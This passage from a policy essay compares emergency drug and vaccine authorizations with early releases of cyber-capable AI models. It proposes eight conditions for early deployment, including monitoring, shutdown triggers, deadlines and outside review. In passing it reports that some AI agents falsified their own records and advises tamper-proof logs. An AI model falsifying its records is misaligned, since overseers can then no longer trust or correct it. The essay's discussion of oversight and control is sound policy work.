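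Many of those claims may have been unfounded, and most injuries after a vaccination are coincidental. But a slow program with a short deadline for filing poorly suits a product whose rare side effects nobody could have known in advance. CDC reasoned in 1976 that vaccination protects the community as well as the person, so the community owes something to people harmed by vaccination. The argument is stronger when the government asks people to accept a vaccine before the usual evidence is available.

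### The end of the emergency authorizations

FDA wrote in its 2020 guidance that an emergency authorization could outlast the public health emergency, and the Covid-19 authorizations did. The emergency ended in May 2023, but FDA did not end the remaining vaccine authorizations until August 27, 2025, more than four and a half years after issuing the first.

By the time FDA ended the emergency authorizations, most adults no longer depended on them. Pfizer's vaccine had won full approval for people aged 16 and over in August 2021, after longer follow-up, and other vaccines were approved later. On the day it ended the authorizations, FDA approved updated vaccines only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. Children under five lost access to Pfizer's vaccine, which had never been fully approved for their age group. Some pediatricians objected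 that healthy young children now had no approved option, while FDA's leaders argued that approval for healthy people at low risk required better evidence of benefit from placebo-controlled trials.

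## Interim conditions for early deployment

The FDA's Covid-19 vaccine authorizations outlasted the emergency by more than two years. Anyone who deploys a product early can decide beforehand how the early period will end and what would end it sooner. The cases suggest eight conditions for early deployment.

### Eight conditions

1. There is evidence of the threat and a date by which it will probably arrive. In 1976, officials had about a dozen confirmed swine flu cases from one army camp, and their warnings grew stronger without any new evidence. A date also lets people check the forecast later.
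2. Defenders can turn early use into protection before that date. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, but Anthropic's public dashboard for November 2, 2026 showed that open-source maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.
3. No safer tool would do. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model already on public sale.
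4. The developer can monitor everyone who has the product. Unapproved users had Mythos Preview for two weeks, and FDA learned the outcome of only one patient for every 1,360 courses of hydroxychloroquine sent out.
5. Each missing safeguard has a named substitute that guards against the same failure. A list of approved users can partly replace refusals, but it would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's own staff were running the models.
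6. Someone has the power to stop the deployment and has agreed in advance what should trigger a stop. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm, and the break-in followed two weeks later.
7. The missing safeguards have a deadline, and early access ends on that date unless a reviewer renews it. OpenAI left its standards for Critical models unwritten in April 2025 and still had not published them 16 months later, when it needed them for Astra.
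8. Someone who does not profit from the release has approved it. FDA insisted on two months of follow-up for Covid-19 vaccines although the White House objected.

Customers also need a way to shut the model down. An opinion article in TechRadar advises companies to name one person who can cut off a cybersecurity model without convening a committee, to rehearse the shutdown before the model sees sensitive data, and to keep logs where the model can't change them. The advice about logs is sound, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records in July.

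There is no reason to hurry if there is no real threat, if defenders can't use the tool in time, or if a safer tool would do, and better controls won't change that. The other five conditions are mostly up to the developer. If it fails one, it can fix the problem or release the tool to fewer people.

### How the cases measure up

The table judges each deployment by what the people in charge could have known when it began.

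| Condition | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026 | CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, evidenced threat | Partly met | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Capacity to use it in time | Partly met | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Met | Met |
| No safer tool | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
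| Exposure within monitoring | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Met |
| Named substitutes | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Triggers and power to stop | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Deadline for finishing | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Disinterested review | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Partly met | Met |

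Convalescent plasma would score about the same as hydroxychloroquine. The table omits GPT-2 because nobody urgently needed it for defense, and Astra because OpenAI considered its safeguards complete.

Several marks are open to dispute. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it said only that comparable abilities would spread before long, and it did not give a range of dates until June. By August the evidence was better. Aspen Digital (2026), part of a US policy institute, reports that the UK AI Security Institute had put GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face's responders used, four to seven months behind the leading models. Google had also caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped to develop. This evidence is enough to count the threat condition as met for GPT-5.6-Cyber, though a stricter judge might want proof that attackers could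 match that model.

Mythos Preview gets "partly met" for exposure because Anthropic's probes checked what users asked for, but the intruders still had access when Bloomberg reported on them. "Not met" would also be fair. Its mark for the deadline is low because Anthropic had not committed to a date and partners could not have held it to one, even though a public version with safeguards followed in nine weeks.

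Hydroxychloroquine is rated "unknown" for capacity because in March 2020 nobody knew whether the drug would protect anyone. The FDA was right that no approved treatment existed, but doctors could have given the drug more safely inside a trial. For the 1976 vaccine, the safer option was to store the doses, but officials disagreed about whether they could then vaccinate people fast enough. The officials who reconsidered that program had no financial stake in it, but they included the people who had proposed it.

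The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine met the conditions best and CrowdStrike's update met them worst, which fits how they turned out. This is weak support for the conditions, because they were drawn from these same cases and because Mythos Preview did little known harm without fully meeting any of them. A fairer test needs a case that wasn't used to write the conditions.

### Cancer drugs and unfinished trials

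FDA's accelerated approval program, which dates from 1992, is a good test of the deadline condition. Unlike an emergency authorization, it requires no declared emergency. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease once the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumor size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better. FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

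Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, counted 129 such approvals from 2013 to 2023, treating each use of a drug as a separate approval. Only 46 of them, from 2013 to 2017, were old enough to have more than five years of follow-up. Of those 46:

- 20 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial.
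- 29 (63%) had become regular approvals.
- 10 (22%) had left the market.
- 7 (15%) were still waiting for an answer after a median of 6.3 years.

At least nine approvals therefore became regular without a demonstrated benefit of either kind. FDA converted 48 approvals across the whole period, seven of them based on tumor shrinkage, sometimes combined with how long it lasted. It converted one despite a negative trial. These drugs may still help patients, because a trial that didn't measure survival can't rule out a gain in survival. But AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes Cliff's warning that FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

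Early access also did a lot of good. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimate that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, received cancer drugs early between 2012 and 2020 and gained about 76,000 years of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain, and 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that FDA later withdrew. The program depends on quickly identifying which drugs work, because delaying every drug would have taken years of life from many patients, while keeping every drug would have left the failures on sale.

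Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to shorten the time to regular approval. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 accelerated approvals that became regular. The median time to conversion was 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. This may be partly because companies start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed. But the timing itself probably matters too, because early access makes it harder to recruit patients for a trial, as critics of the convalescent plasma authorization feared.

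In December 2022 Congress let FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval or within a set time afterward. The statute, available on govinfo, also requires the government to specify conditions for the trial by the day of approval. FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) lists enrollment targets and a completion date as possible conditions. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a company doesn't run its trial diligently.

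Under the draft, FDA would normally count a trial as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and is making enough progress to meet it. If FDA expects patients to drop out or stop enrolling once the drug is on sale, it may require full enrollment before then. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a trial that has to wait for an outbreak. The 46 older approvals predate the law, so they can't show whether it works.

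For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to have a prototype of the missing safeguard in testing on the day of early release, with staff assigned to it and a date for the final test. A promise to start building it afterward would not be enough.

### When temporary access becomes permanent

The seven unresolved cancer approvals support the common objection that interim conditions tend to become permanent. Once a company is selling a product without a costly safeguard, it has little reason to finish the safeguard, and customers who depend on the product will resist losing it. The usual approach makes this worse because access continues until someone ends it. If access instead expires on a fixed date, the developer has to make the case for continuing it.

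A lapse can hurt the defenders it is supposed to protect. When the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers had no time to prepare. A developer can reduce the harm from a planned lapse by announcing its date at the start and letting users finish urgent work, much as patients may stay on a drug after the FDA revokes its emergency authorization. The developer should also keep a safer model available during the lapse.

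A deadline applies only to products that someone has declared unfinished. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of approvals for adult cancer drugs. Most were regular approvals for expanded uses that rested on surrogate measures, so they fell outside the accelerated program and its requirement to confirm clinical benefit. An AI developer could similarly avoid a deadline by calling its safeguards complete. The decision that safeguards are complete therefore needs as much outside scrutiny as the decision to release before they are.

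### Choosing which defenders go first

The conditions limit how many people should have an unfinished product, but don't specify who. The most detailed proposal for deciding that is differential access. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) define it as shaping access to AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, and trace the term to their 2025 report.

The 2025 framework offers developers three approaches:

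- Promote Access suits models that add little to what attackers already have. The developer releases them widely and actively helps defenders adopt them.
- Manage Access suits more dangerous models. Vetted users get more than the public does, in tiers, with closer monitoring at the higher ones.
- Deny by Default is for models that could, for example, give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get access, but the developer still looks for ways to help the others.

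To choose among them, a developer rates the model from 0 to 6 in several areas of cyber skill and uses the highest score. The developer then rates defenders by how much depends on them and how well they could secure and use the model. Makers of operating systems and other "keystone" defenders score high on both. Many energy companies are just as critical but lack the staff to use the model. Independent security researchers can use it well, but there are many of them and they are hard to supervise, so they would be among the first to lose access if the danger rose.

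Under the framework, defenders would get a service instead of access to the most dangerous models. The developer or a government would use the model to run simulated attacks on a defender's systems and report the weaknesses. This would satisfy the exposure condition better than any list of users. But the operator would need access to sensitive systems, and the service might be too expensive for the organizations that need it most.

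The framework closely fits the conditions on capacity and exposure. It also considers whether a simpler tool would be enough. It reviews five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure and finds that bad configuration was the main or only problem in each. For instance, the attackers who shut down the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote login that had no second check of the user's identity. A utility in that position needs the second check more urgently than an advanced model.

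The framework is less helpful in describing the threat, because it leaves most of the description of realistic attacks to later research and acknowledges that access limits are hard to justify without that description. It proposes an internal company panel that could suspend access in an emergency, which partly meets the stopping condition but not the condition on disinterested review. A user's access could end once a particular job is done, but the framework sets no deadline for finishing safeguards and does not otherwise require the developer to finish them.

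### Small defenders

Ee and Kraprayoon have since argued that choosing the right users is not enough. They wrote their 2026 proposal for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, two months after Project Glasswing began. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure anyone. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but it vaccinated too few of its elderly and used weaker vaccines, so it suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened.

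They want a government-backed effort modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. It would begin by deciding whom to help first, with priority for energy, water, transport, communications and software that many sectors share. They would also consider how long each service takes to recover. A well-protected power grid may be back in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

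The next task would be to turn models into tools that such organizations can use. National laboratories could supply digital copies of industrial control systems, so engineers could test a tool without risking a real plant. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. The government would also pay for engineers to work inside hospitals, ports and utilities, because many of them could not install the tools alone.

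This is the best available plan for meeting the capacity condition, and most of it doesn't require anyone to release an unfinished model. A hospital can benefit from an engineer and a well-tested tool built on a public model. The plan includes much less about what should replace a missing safeguard or who could halt a release, so it complements the eight conditions but can't replace them.

It also partly answers the objection that strict conditions protect large companies and leave small ones exposed. Aspen Digital makes a strong version of that objection, arguing that attackers can download open-weight models only months behind the best American ones, so limits on the best models may do little to stop attackers while keeping those models from defenders. But Aspen Digital also warns that handing out models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal." A small utility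 given only access would have a long list of possible flaws and nobody to sort it.

Some small defenders, such as a skilled two-person security firm or the maintainer of a widely used code library, could use the model well but may not have the paperwork or the size to qualify for access. A developer could reserve places for them, or scan their code and send them only the findings it has checked. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, keeping small defenders out protects very little, and the developer should relax its limits.

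### A model three months short of its classifier

Suppose a company has a model that finds software flaws and shows which ones attackers could exploit. Its weights are secure, but the classifier meant to block misuse will not be ready for three months. The company wants to give the model to 40 organizations now.

An outside laboratory expects attackers to have a similar model in eight months, so the threat has an estimated date and some evidence behind it. In a two-week trial, the organizations fixed dangerous flaws at a rate of 120 a month with the new model and 30 a month with the best public one. Deploying now would fix 270 more dangerous flaws over the three months. There are thousands to find, so the organizations would not make up that difference before attackers have a similar model.

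The company allows five named people per organization. Together, these users set off about 100 alerts a day, and the company's analysts can check 120. In place of the classifier, a person reviews each request for a working exploit before the model answers it. Users log in with hardware keys. The model runs on isolated machines because the classifier would also have stopped some of the model's own attacks. An engineer on duty can suspend access within 15 minutes and must do so if an unapproved person gets in or the model touches a system outside its task. Access expires after three months. An outside reviewer has approved the plan.

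If each dangerous flaw left open costs $2 million, the extra fixes are worth $540 million. If the plan still leaves a 1% chance of a $30 billion disaster over the three months, the expected harm is $300 million. All eight conditions hold, and the company should go ahead.

The answer reverses if the public model is better than the company thought. If the organizations could use it to fix more than 70 dangerous flaws a month, the company should wait. At 100 a month, for example, the new model would add only 60 fixes over three months, worth $120 million. A fair trial of the public model is therefore one of the most useful things the company can do before it decides, and it takes only two weeks.

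Other changes matter less. If the company admitted 400 organizations, it would get about 1,000 alerts a day and could not check most of them, but it could still admit 40 instead. If attackers already had a similar model, the case for deploying early would probably be stronger, because defenders would need the fixes immediately and a leak would add less danger.

If the classifier takes six months, early access adds 540 fixes, worth $1.08 billion, while the chance of disaster rises to about 2% and the expected harm to $600 million. The net gain from early release doubles from $240 million to $480 million. By this arithmetic, a company that neglects its safeguards gets a better argument for releasing without them. The deadline removes that reward because customers lose access if the company is late, and the company must then persuade the reviewer to restore access.

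### Who checks the developer's figures

Almost every number in that example would come from the company that wants to release the model. If the true chance of disaster is 2% instead of 1%, the expected harm over three months is $600 million and the company should wait. Nobody can estimate such a small probability precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%, so an honest but hopeful company could easily choose the figure that favors release.

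An outside reviewer can't measure it either, but has less reason to lean toward the lower figure. Such reviewers are hard to find. Anthropic says no well-established organizations review risk reports yet. Government institutes such as Britain's test what models can do, which is only part of what a reviewer would need to assess. The 2025 framework suggests letting an independent body vet users, partly because an applicant may be the developer's competitor. The same body could check whether the interim safeguards exist and work.

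Independent reviewers can still make bad decisions. The FDA had nothing to gain from hydroxychloroquine, yet it authorized the drug after misjudging the dose. The US government had no financial stake in Fable 5 when it suspended the model without explaining its security concern. A reviewer therefore needs technical skill and must explain its decisions, and the developer needs a way to appeal.

Until such reviewers exist, a developer can at least publish its answers to the eight conditions before release, with the dates and figures behind them. Some details, such as the exact triggers for cutting off a user, would help attackers. For these, the developer could follow the method of Anthropic's ledger of software flaws and publish a hash of the details on the day of release, then the details themselves once they are harmless. Anyone could then confirm that the developer had not rewritten its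 triggers after something went wrong.
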